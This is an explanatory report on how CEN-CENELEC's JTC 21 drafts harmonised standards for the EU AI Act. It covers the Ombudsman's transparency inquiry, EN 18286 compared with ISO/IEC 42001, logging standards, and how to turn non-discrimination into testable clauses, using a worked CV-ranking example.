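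The European Commission considers industry's central role reasonable. Turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes engineers who know how the systems work, and companies are the main users of the resulting standards. This is a good reason to have many company experts in the working groups, but a weaker one for keeping their employers secret, because disclosure would not make their knowledge less useful.

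### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints of maladministration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, so a complaint about JTC 21 has to concern how the Commission supervises them.

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. On 16 July, before it had an answer, it complained to the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho. The campaign group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It proposed rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws. In late August the Commission replied that it held none of the requested documents.

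The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked 13 questions and listed the documents she wanted to inspect, including the names and affiliations of JTC 21's members. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court held that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail, and in March 2024 it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

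The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It called the quotation about its responsibility incomplete. It accepted that it has a central role before, during and after drafting, but maintained that the technical content is a matter for the standards bodies. It said the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. It also said that CEN and CENELEC hold the committee's documents, although at least five Commission officials can open JTC 21's folders on the platform.

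The Commission also gave a legal reason for secrecy. In 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because of their legal effects. A standard has these effects only once the Commission cites it, so the Commission argued that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It said releasing these documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It added that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and that the European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after it is cited.

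The Commission also rejected the rules for expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a requirement that would bar companies that make AI systems from JTC 21. That is a good argument against copying the conflict-of-interest rule, but not against publishing a list of employers. On publishing the list, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

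CEN and CENELEC supplied a statement, which the Commission attached. Under their internal regulations, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work, but every draft goes to a public enquiry. They stressed that they had done more to inform the public about AI than is customary for other standards, citing JTC 21's website, LinkedIn group and inclusiveness newsletter. Their code of conduct is also less strict than the campaigners' report suggests. The report quotes a rule against revealing other participants' identity or affiliation, but the full rule covers the use of information that is not in the official minutes, and participants can waive it by consenting. Still, one non-profit expert understood the confidentiality rules to forbid any discussion of who is on the committee.

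Anjinho was satisfied with much of this, but not with transparency. In a letter of 30 April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), she pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards, not on whether the public interest might also require disclosing minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before mid-June to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

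The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, subjects their standards to a meaningful review before approval, and is working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Her office led with these points when it announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

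The decision does not oblige CEN or CENELEC to publish anything, and the Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission either. Binding rules could come from the standardisation regulation the Commission proposed in October 2026. EUbusiness reports that it would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities, and add requirements on transparency and accountability. The duty on national bodies could matter most, because they cast the votes.

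## Whether to adopt an international text or write a European one

For each subject in the Commission's request, the experts in JTC 21 first have to decide where the text will come from. According to a note in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of EN 18286 that the two bodies opened to comment that October, a European standards organisation can adopt an existing international standard, adapt one or develop a new one. ISO and IEC had already been working on AI standards for three years when JTC 21 began.

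A standard's prefix usually shows whether the drafters adopted an international text or wrote a European one. "EN ISO/IEC" marks a text from the international bodies, while "EN" alone, as in EN 18286, normally marks a European text. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft, and "FprEN" marks a final draft.

### The routes and the agreements behind them

| Route | Time | Control over the content |
|---|---|---|
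| Adopt unchanged | Shortest if a finished text exists. Otherwise the Europeans wait for ISO and IEC | National bodies from all over the world decide |
| Adopt with changes | The Europeans have to agree on each change, and look at it again whenever ISO and IEC revise the original | Shared |
| Write a new text | Longest, because the committee has to agree on the scope and then on every clause | European national bodies decide |

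Drafters can also mix these routes by writing a European text that refers to an international one. The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that a "normative" reference makes the other document indispensable, so a provider has to follow both. Smith adds that once the Commission cites the European standard, following the international text also counts towards the presumption of conformity, but only for the parts that the European standard refers to.

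Two agreements encourage the Europeans to consider international standards before writing their own. One is the 1991 Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, which is meant to stop them from developing the same standard twice. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), ISO takes the lead when technical experts already agree on a problem, and CEN works alongside it or builds on the result. The two organisations can also put a single draft through both systems, so their members vote on the same text at about the same time.

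The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 is the counterpart for IEC and CENELEC. CENELEC normally offers a new project to IEC before starting its own, which helps explain why almost three-quarters of its publications come from IEC. There has since been a break in joint drafting with ISO and IEC, so this way of working may not be available for every future standard.

Neither agreement forces CEN and CENELEC to accept a text that doesn't fit EU law. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a page of published answers, says that international standards are preferred and that new ones are reserved for where the international texts do not match the AI Act, which was often the case.

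### Why the existing international texts fell short

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released the policy brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* on 24 October 2024 (Harte, 2025, *Harmonised Standards for the European Artificial Intelligence Act*). The brief's main objection to international AI standards is that they tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

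ISO 31000, the general ISO guidance on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Suppose the CV-ranking tool gives women slightly lower scores than equally qualified men. Rejected applicants rarely learn how a tool ranked them, so few will complain, and a company using the ISO definition could honestly record a small risk to its revenue and reputation. Under the Act's definition, the jobs those women lose count as harm even if nobody discovers the bias.

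The Joint Research Centre also wanted standards that deal with products. A company can have a sensible AI policy, trained staff and regular management reviews, and still sell a bad tool. The brief therefore called for standards that cover each AI system from the first idea through monitoring and updates after sale. It suggested using harmonised standards for other product laws as a model, with additions for software and fundamental rights.

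Many existing documents were also too vague. A text that contains only recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, because it requires nothing of a provider. But the brief also warned against adding many abstract requirements. It said standards should tell providers how to choose suitable measures and thresholds, and what evidence they need to justify the choice, rather than set an error rate for every kind of system. The CV-ranking company would still set its own limits, but an outsider could check its reasons.

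In 2024 the existing international standards were also too old to address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. The Commission's request excludes the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, but it covers high-risk products that contain one, such as a recruitment tool built on a chatbot's language model.

The gap was widest in risk management, where the Joint Research Centre found that ISO and IEC took "a very different approach" to objectives and definitions. International work on data had a similar flaw, since it served an organisation's broader aims and did not tie data checks to the risks of a particular system. Other subjects offered more to reuse. In its brief, the Centre recommended ISO's general documents on conformity assessment, known as the CASCO toolbox, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security. It also thought that an international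 list of the facts an AI provider should disclose could be a solid foundation for the transparency standard if it covered risks to individuals and society.

The brief states that its views are not necessarily the Commission's official position. It is hardly neutral, since the centre helps the Commission to steer the standards work, but readers can check its main point by comparing the definitions of risk. The brief also acknowledges that writing new texts led to delays, because the experts often struggled to agree on which projects to start and what these should cover.

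JTC 21's programme largely follows the brief's reasoning. An annex to the October 2025 draft lists the main companions to EN 18286, which cover risk management, datasets, cybersecurity and "trustworthiness". All of them have plain EN numbers. International texts appear further down the annex, as supporting documents on logging and on testing language-processing systems.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 compared

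Quality management shows the difference best, because it now has both an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and a European one, EN 18286. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a presentation by Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) for BSI, the British standards body, sums up the contrast as "Different object. Different criteria. Different beneficiary."

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
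|---|---|---|
| Object | An organisation and the way it governs AI | A defined set of AI systems and the provider's procedures for them |
| Main users | Any organisation involved with AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Controls | The organisation selects them from an annex | Duties apply to each system |
| After the sale | The organisation reviews its own performance | The provider monitors each system until nobody uses it any more |
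| Serious incidents | Nothing equivalent to the Act's reporting duty | Reports to authorities within fixed deadlines |
| Effect under the AI Act | None | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers |

The vocabulary used in ISO 9001, the best-known quality standard, defines quality as how well something meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. A company that sells CV-ranking software, for example, has employers as customers, and they may be happy with a tool that treats applicants unfairly. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 instead defines quality as meeting legal requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly distinguishes this from meeting customers' expectations.

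ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. But the organisation then decides how to respond to the results in light of its own objectives, and the standard does not require that decision to meet the requirements of the AI Act.

**What each obliges.** A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and chooses controls. The company behind the CV-ranking tool would have to do much of this under EN 18286 too, but for a list of named products. The draft requires it to:

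- choose, for each essential requirement of the Act, how it will comply, and supply objective evidence if it does not rely on a cited standard or a common specification;
- turn the legal requirements into features of the tool that are unambiguous and testable;
- write test plans with numerical limits or other verifiable criteria for passing;
- check suppliers of data and software, and keep control over what they deliver;
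- review changes to the tool and record which version each customer has;
- collect information on how the tool performs in use, including feedback from people it affects.

The draft's most concrete duty is to report serious incidents. The provider must tell the authorities once it finds a causal link with its system, or considers one reasonably plausible. The limit is two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for everything else. Serious incidents include breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the ranking tool could require a report within fifteen days.

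An auditor assessing the company against ISO/IEC 42001 would look at its policy, its risk assessments and whether it applies the controls it selected. Under EN 18286, the auditor could pick one version of the tool, trace a requirement from the law to the design, the test plan and the test results, and see whether a test was missing or a result was outside the limit.

However, the company sets that limit, and EN 18286 contains no figure to check it against. The company could tolerate a large gap between the scores of men and women. The auditor could ask whether the test follows best practice and whether others can reproduce it, as the draft requires, but would need another standard or the law itself to judge whether the result is acceptable.

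Some of the draft's provisions on rights are also only recommendations. A provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, and an annex describes how to identify vulnerable groups, inform them properly and report back to them. An example in the draft describes consulting workers and their representatives as essential when developing recruitment systems, but examples aren't binding, so an auditor could not fail a company for skipping it.

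### What EN 18286 leaves uncovered

The draft's Annex ZA, the table that matches its clauses to the law, covers most of Article 17 and the duty in Article 72 to monitor products after sale. It covers only the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires providers to prepare technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The table omits the rules on what the documentation must contain. The draft leaves the main product requirements to other standards.

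| Subject | What EN 18286 contains | Where the detail should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A duty to have a risk management system | prEN 18228 |
| Data (Article 10) | A duty to have data procedures | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias |
| Logging (Article 12) | A duty to log relevant data "as appropriate" | prEN 18229-1, with ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | A duty to test against limits that the provider sets | prEN 18229-2 |
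| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | A duty to specify it for each system | prEN 18282 |

Article 17 of the Act includes risk management in the quality management system, but Annex ZA lists this part as covered only if the provider's risk management complies with Article 9. Until a standard on risk management is available, the provider has to demonstrate that compliance by its own means.

The drafters could have closed these gaps by making the other standards compulsory. Smith calls the draft's lack of normative references a deliberate choice, which lets providers set up a quality management system without having to use particular technical methods. A rejected applicant therefore depends on the CV-ranking company to choose its methods well.

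According to notes in the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the rules on top management, the quality policy and quality objectives are modified versions of clauses in ISO/IEC 42001. The rule on documenting failures to meet a requirement is identical to the one in ISO/IEC 42001. EN 18286 is therefore a new European standard with some international parts, roughly as the Joint Research Centre had proposed a year earlier.

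The scope of the text that went to the final vote also defines its audience more clearly. According to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, it is now primarily intended for organisations that place high-risk AI systems on the market or put them into service. Naderi and colleagues went through the clauses to see how other providers could use the standard. They concluded that these providers could be audited on about 47% of it as it stands and on another 37% after some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% loses its meaning without the Act's duties.

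### Logging, where the two levels divide the work

For logging, JTC 21 combined an international base with a European text. Much of the automatic record-keeping that Article 12 requires is ordinary engineering. Timestamps, for example, work the same way everywhere, but which events matter under the AI Act depends on European law.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the international text, describes common logging capabilities, sets requirements and supplies an information model (a shared structure for the records). It also covers security, privacy and performance. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the European text, refers to it normatively and adds the legal purposes that logs must serve. They must help identify situations in which a system becomes a risk or changes substantially, support monitoring after sale, and let the organisations that use the system monitor it.

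Under the European draft, the provider decides how much to record based on the harm that could occur. If the harm is irreversible, the provider has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and establish its cause. For example, a job applicant might learn a year later, after someone else got the job, that a ranking tool had misread her CV. If the provider treats a lost job as irreversible, it can't delete the logs after a month.

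The draft also defines traceability. The logs must allow the authority or the provider to reconstruct enough of the system's behaviour to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Further rules apply to systems that recognise people remotely by their faces or other physical features. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, lists the records these systems need, including the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

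Different experts wrote the two halves. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, SC 42's group on foundational standards is responsible for ISO/IEC 24970, and JTC 21's engineering group follows it on the European side. JTC 21's group on foundational and societal questions wrote prEN 18229-1.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) shows how the Vienna Agreement saves work. Its cover is marked "ISO/CEN parallel processing", and the European enquiry began two days after the international vote on the same text opened on 18 November 2025. In exchange, the Europeans give up sole control of the text. The cover shows that it belongs to SC 42, whose secretariat is at ANSI, the American standards body, and countries with no interest in the AI Act vote on it.

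The European half has been slower. CEN's catalogue lists its enquiry as due on 12 February 2025, but the enquiry began on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months late. By early June, Smith reports, the international text had reached its final draft. A European text also has to wait for any documents it relies on, and prEN 18229-1 refers normatively to both the unfinished risk management standard and ISO/IEC 24970.

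A change in scope may also have contributed to the delay. In October 2025 the draft of EN 18286 still described prEN 18229-1 as a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The version of prEN 18229-1 that went out for comment in May 2026 covers only logging. The shared base therefore helped with logging, the most technical of the three subjects, but the drafters had to find another place for transparency and human oversight, which depend more on people.

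### The case for reusing more

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that global companies prefer international standards to national or regional ones because these create a level playing field. The European Files, a Brussels policy magazine, says the agreements with ISO and IEC lower trade barriers and help companies comply with different sets of rules.

*Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, by the industry association Bitkom, turns this preference into specific demands. It urges the Commission to use existing industry practice wherever possible, base conformity assessment on the CASCO documents, and cut the number of projects to what the Act strictly requires. JTC 21 had 37 standardisation activities under way in October 2024, which helps explain the last demand. Bitkom also wanted 24 more months before the high-risk duties apply, a longer postponement than legislators later granted.

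There is little dispute about conformity assessment, since the Joint Research Centre recommended the same documents. Bitkom's argument is weaker for the standards at the centre of the programme, which are the ones in dispute. CEN and CENELEC could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged in far less time than it took to write EN 18286. But Naderi and colleagues compared ISO/IEC 42001 with six of the duties in Article 17 and found that it did not address three of them: the compliance strategy, the reporting of serious incidents and communication with authorities. The Commission could hardly have cited such a text as sufficient for Article 17, so companies would have had a standard earlier, but without a presumption of conformity.

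Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 with changes might have worked better, but the drafters would have had to replace its concept of risk, add the missing duties and apply the standard to individual products. Companies would then have had two quite different standards with almost the same name, and the Europeans would have had to redo their changes whenever ISO and IEC revised the original.

The extra work the European text causes is harder to estimate. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap with ISO/IEC 42001 as high in management, planning, documentation and review, and see the main additions in product-level duties such as testing and incident reporting. A company that already follows the international standard would therefore keep much of its management system. However, this assessment comes from BSI, which sells certification and training for these standards. BSI also states in its slides that every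 provider of a high-risk system will need an outside assessment, which is wrong for recruitment tools. No independent study has yet measured the cost for companies that use both standards.

The benefits of reuse also depend on the company. A multinational that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate saves money with every clause the Europeans adopt. The small Dutch company that sells its CV-ranking tool only in the EU saves little, because it has no foreign rules to satisfy. It mainly needs a standard that the Commission will cite, and needs it before December 2027.

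## Turning fundamental rights into requirements that can be checked

JTC 21's experts have to turn legal duties into clauses that an outsider can check, wherever they take their text from. Non-discrimination is among the hardest duties to treat this way. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. *Standardised bias* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) notes that the Commission's 2023 request also mentioned "proxy discrimination", which happens when a system relies on something that stands in for a protected characteristic. For example, a CV-ranking tool that is not given an applicant's sex can still mark down career breaks, which women take more often.

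Neither text specifies what an engineer should measure or what result is good enough. Davis and Schmidt think CEN and CENELEC could fail by writing a standard that is either too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the many systems it has to cover.

### From "no discrimination" to a clause

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A drafter could write "the system shall not discriminate", but that only repeats the law, and an examiner would have no way to test it. For a testable clause on the CV-ranking tool, the drafter has to decide:

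- which groups to compare, since a tool can treat men and women equally overall and still reject most older women;
- what to count, such as selections or mistakes;
- which applicants to test the tool on, and how many;
- what result counts as a pass, if any;
- what the company must do, and record, when it finds a difference.

The company also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. That is fairly easy for sex, but EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion or health. Article 10(5) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Davenport, who convenes the JTC 21 group that drafts the standards on bias and datasets, marks this provision as "not being standardised currently" in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. Providers may therefore get a method for measuring ethnic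 bias without guidance on when they may collect the data for it.

### One tool and several measures of fairness

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. In each group, the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. It therefore picks 45 men (40 qualified and 5 unqualified) and 31 women (24 qualified and 7 unqualified).

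| Measure | Men | Women | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants whom the tool rejects | 10 of 50 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | Yes |
| Unqualified applicants whom it selects | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | Yes |
| All applicants whom it selects | 45 of 100 (45%) | 31 of 100 (31%) | No, the ratio is 0.69 |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 40 of 45 (89%) | 24 of 31 (77%) | No |

The company can truthfully say that its tool makes mistakes equally often for men and women. But a rejected applicant can point out that the tool selected women at only 0.69 times the rate of men, below the 0.8 that a US rule of thumb treats as a warning sign. An employer might notice that a smaller share of the women on the shortlist are qualified than of the men, and start to distrust the tool when it recommends a woman.

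The conflict follows from the arithmetic. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects, and *f* the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. The group's selection rate is then *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is the difference in *q* multiplied by (*t* − *f*), which here is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. The gap disappears only if men and women are equally qualified, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the tool doesn't distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

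To reach a ratio of 0.8, the company could select 36 women instead of 31. If the five extra women were all unqualified, the tool would select 17% of unqualified women but still only 10% of unqualified men. The company could also reduce the number of men it selects from 45 to 38. If the seven men it dropped were all qualified, the tool would select 66% of qualified men, down from 80%. Either way, the error rates would no longer be equal.

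The example also assumes that somebody knows who is qualified. Suppose the company relied on past managers' ratings, and the managers had underrated ten of the 70 women recorded as unqualified. The tool selects those ten at the same rate as the rest of the 70, so it selects one of the ten. This means 40 women are actually qualified and the tool selects 25 of them, or about 63%, compared with 80% of qualified men. The company's test report would still show equal error rates.

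The measured gap also depends partly on chance. With 100 applicants in each group, the 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, at the usual 95% confidence level. A second test could show almost no gap or one nearly twice as large. If a clause doesn't set a minimum sample size or explain how to handle uncertainty, some tools would pass and others would fail by chance.

Gornet and Maxwell describe a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, software used in the United States to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. Journalists accused the software of penalising African Americans by one measure of fairness, but it met another measure that its maker used.

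How an engineer combines results across groups can also hide a problem. Gornet and Maxwell explain that some measures in facial recognition compare the groups with the highest and lowest error rates, while others average across all groups. Comparing the extremes can give very different results after small changes in the test. The average is steadier but can hide a high error rate for one group. For example, a system with error rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 9% for four groups has the same average as one with 3% for every group.

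### A threshold, a justification or a record

Drafters can respond to these conflicts with three kinds of clause. The wording in the table is invented, as is the tool.

| Type of clause | Possible wording | Result for the CV-ranking tool | What the examiner cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | "Each group's selection rate shall be at least 0.8 times the highest group's rate" | It fails, but would pass a clause that required equal error rates | Whether the limit suits this job and these applicants |
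| Duty to measure and justify | "The provider shall report selection and error rates for each group and justify any difference above a limit set in advance" | It can pass if the company shows how it established who was qualified | Whether the justification is good enough |
| Duty to document | "The provider shall record how it examined the system for bias" | It passes with almost any honest record | Whether the tool treats women fairly |

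A clause that sets a fixed threshold is the easiest to check, and the company can't switch to a more flattering measure. But a tool that picked applicants by lottery would easily meet the 0.8 threshold on average, although it would be useless to employers and unfair to good applicants. Gornet and Maxwell add that a company could call its system "fair enough" once it had passed and stop trying to improve it.

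A duty to measure and justify gives the examiner less certainty but more information. Some evidence suggests that measurement can influence companies even without a pass mark. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes scores on its facial recognition benchmark, which includes several fairness tests, and Gornet and Maxwell report that companies compete for the best scores. The CV-ranking company, however, would test its own tool and could leave the results unpublished.

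A duty to document is the least burdensome requirement for companies. It helps an authority investigate a later complaint, but does little for applicants before then, because a company can thoroughly document a poor test.

For bias, the duty to measure and justify looks like the best of the three, provided the standard also specifies which measures the company must report and how to calculate them. Otherwise, the company can meet the duty by measuring whatever its tool does well.

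### Who should choose the measure

The provider knows its product best but also has the most to gain from a convenient choice of measure. Gornet and Maxwell expect manufacturers to display the measure that makes their system look unbiased and leave out the others. The company behind the CV-ranking tool, for example, would choose error rates. A standard that only listed the accepted measures could make this worse, because the company could then present its preferred one as officially approved.

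If JTC 21 chose the measure instead, every provider would have to use the same one. But a committee with heavy industry representation would then decide how to weigh employers' interests against applicants'. Corporate Europe Observatory objects that defining bias or fairness is a political matter, even if the technology industry presents it as technical. Legislators have the best claim to make political choices, yet they left this one open in the AI Act. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to answer the legal and political questions that the requirements raise.

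Courts do answer these questions, but one case at a time and usually after the harm is done. Under EU equality law, a neutral-looking practice that puts women at a disadvantage can be lawful if the employer shows that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A ratio of 0.69 might start such a case, but the court would consider the employer's justification before deciding it.

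The choice can be divided, with JTC 21 requiring all providers of recruitment tools to report the same full set of measures, the company explaining its result for the job in question, and authorities and courts judging the explanation. This is close to the "ethical disclosure by default" that Gornet and Maxwell take from the legal scholars Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, who want standards to give users, regulators and judges the information they need to assess a system. It only works if the company discloses the figures, at least to the employer who buys the tool.

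### Whether a standard can certify respect for rights

The 14-point gap supports Gornet and Maxwell's argument that no standard can certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend on context and a judge has to assess them. The company sells the same tool to many employers, and an examiner who tests it before sale doesn't see how any of them will use it.

The presumption of conformity adds to the difficulty because it puts drafters under pressure to say what is good enough. Gornet and Maxwell also expect consumers to take the CE mark as a sign that an AI system respects their rights. If they do, a poor certificate could leave people worse informed than having no certificate.

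They would therefore keep three decisions out of standards: which definition of fairness applies to a given use, how much unfairness is tolerable, and how much performance a provider should give up to reduce it. Standards could still set out how to assess a system's impact on rights and include advice for companies on their internal organisation, such as what an ethics officer may decide.

Article 9 of the AI Act applies the same test of acceptable remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the contrast with product safety is not as sharp as claimed. Under the Act, the provider has to decide what is acceptable before the tool goes on sale. Much of the objection therefore applies to the Act itself, and drafters can't remove the problem by leaving rights out of the standards.

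Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that harmonised standards should cover fundamental rights. She is a law professor at Artois University and a volunteer expert on the French standards committee for AI. She reasons from the purpose of the law. AI systems are classed as high-risk partly because they can infringe fundamental rights, and the Act requires providers to reduce those risks. Harmonised standards are supposed to translate the Act's requirements, so a standard that ignored rights would leave some of those requirements out.

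Ho-Dac adds that engineers and technology companies can learn from standards how their systems affect people's rights. In her view, legislators do not abandon their responsibility by using standards this way, since the standards only support the law. She accepts some criticisms of the standards process and regrets that neither the bill nor the Commission's draft request explained how to bring rights into a standard. The final request of 2025 requires expertise in rights but still gives no method.

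Ho-Dac's case that standards should deal with rights is the more convincing one, because Article 9 leaves little choice. On what compliance proves, however, Gornet and Maxwell have the stronger argument. A standard can require the CV-ranking company to look for harm to women and act on what it finds, but following it doesn't show that no woman suffered discrimination.

Drafters also have to decide which rights to cover. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) counts 17 rights named in the Act's preamble and points out that their legal force differs. The EU's Court of Justice has held that individuals can rely directly on the Charter's right to non-discrimination, but not on workers' right to information and consultation, which needs more specific legislation. A clause on bias in recruitment therefore has a firmer legal basis than one that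 requires companies to consult workers.

### What the drafters told Gornet

In a doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) later interviewed JTC 21 experts about how they handle these problems. The thesis reports that the emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver good standards on time. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts, who were the most likely to know about rights, were often frustrated because they lacked time and money for the work.

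Gornet concludes that standards bodies have been cautious, keeping their texts general and so avoiding hard choices about values. The thesis also covers 436 AI ethics charters, which are non-binding statements of principle published by companies, governments and others. Gornet finds that standards now reuse much of the charters' content without making it precise enough to apply. The main example is JTC 21's "trustworthiness framework", which Gornet thinks risks largely repeating existing ethical and legal requirements.

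The interviews help explain why a committee might choose vague wording even if nobody on it wants weak rules. An engineer who isn't sure what counts as discrimination has good reason to copy the wording of the law. But Gornet's thesis, finished in November 2024 and updated in March 2025, predates the drafts now in circulation, and the committee has since split the trustworthiness framework into separate standards. Gornet also co-wrote the article with Maxwell, so the two works are not independent support for the same view.

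Gornet proposes writing standards for particular uses of AI. A standard for recruitment tools could name the groups to compare, the measures to report and the evidence that a candidate is qualified, which would be hard to do in a standard for all high-risk systems. However, writing separate standards would take a lot of work. Davis and Schmidt also think that useful guidance on bias would need many documents, because fairness depends so much on context, and JTC 21 is already late with its general standards.

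More lawyers might also help. Gornet cites the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung, who doubt that engineers on standards committees know human rights case law. Gornet also cites others who propose recruiting experts from more varied backgrounds or training the existing staff. In a written reply to campaigners, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that rights "might appear as a new challenge" for product safety law. It added that rights specialists were already taking part, but their participation alone doesn't show how much of their advice reached the text.

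### What the drafts on bias, data and risk require

CEN and CENELEC keep their working drafts confidential, so most of what the public knows about the bias and dataset standards comes from short summaries. Much more of the risk management standard is public, because its draft has gone out for comment.

The draft standard prEN 18283 contains concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, whether it comes from the data used to build or test a system or from design choices in the algorithm. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft addresses bias that the provider or the organisation using the system did not intend, in line with their specifications for the system.

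Under this limit, if the company deliberately designs its tool to favour uninterrupted careers and women score lower as a result, it could argue that the lower scores follow from its specification and fall outside the standard. A rejected applicant has no say in that specification. In DIN's looser summary of the scope, the standard "includes" bias that is unwanted according to the specification, which leaves room for other kinds of bias. Both summaries also place the standard in the context of the AI Act, so the company would still have to deal with risks to rights under Article 9. Whether a provider can exclude a bias from the standard by intending it will depend on the full text.

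The experts reviewed the bias and dataset drafts together at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026. A working draft on bias went to interested parties in March. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, ETUC used the five-week consultation to propose more guidance on reducing bias. DIN lists a German edition of the draft with a publication date of November 2026.

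The experts can build on existing work on measurement. CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023), a technical report adopted from ISO and IEC, already describes techniques for measuring bias. But a technical report contains no requirements, so it does not oblige companies to act. A later technical specification covers the treatment of unwanted bias. Davis and Schmidt find that the existing documents on data and bias avoid the contested question of what bias is and how to reduce it properly.

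According to ETUC, the draft standard prEN 18284 provides metrics and a method for assessing whether the data used to train, validate and test a system are relevant, representative, complete and correct. It also covers design choices and how the company collects and prepares the data.

Some of this is easy to check. An examiner can count the missing entries in a set of CVs or look for duplicates. But to judge whether the CVs are representative, the company first has to choose whom they should represent. If women are 20% of a firm's past applicants but 45% of the people qualified for the job, a dataset with 20% women matches the past applicants but badly under-represents women relative to the qualified population. A metric can measure how far the dataset is from either group. The choice of group affects applicants much more than the choice of formula, and the public summary does not show who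 chooses the group.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to its scope, providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The CV-ranking company would begin by identifying the tool's intended purpose and how employers might foreseeably misuse it. It would then trace how a hazard could lead to harm. For example, if the company trained the tool on records from firms that promoted few women, qualified women could lose the chance of a job when an employer uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. The company would estimate how likely and how severe this harm is, compare the result with its own criteria, and reduce the risk where necessary. After testing the tool, it would judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable,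 keep the records in a risk management file, and continue to collect information after the sale.

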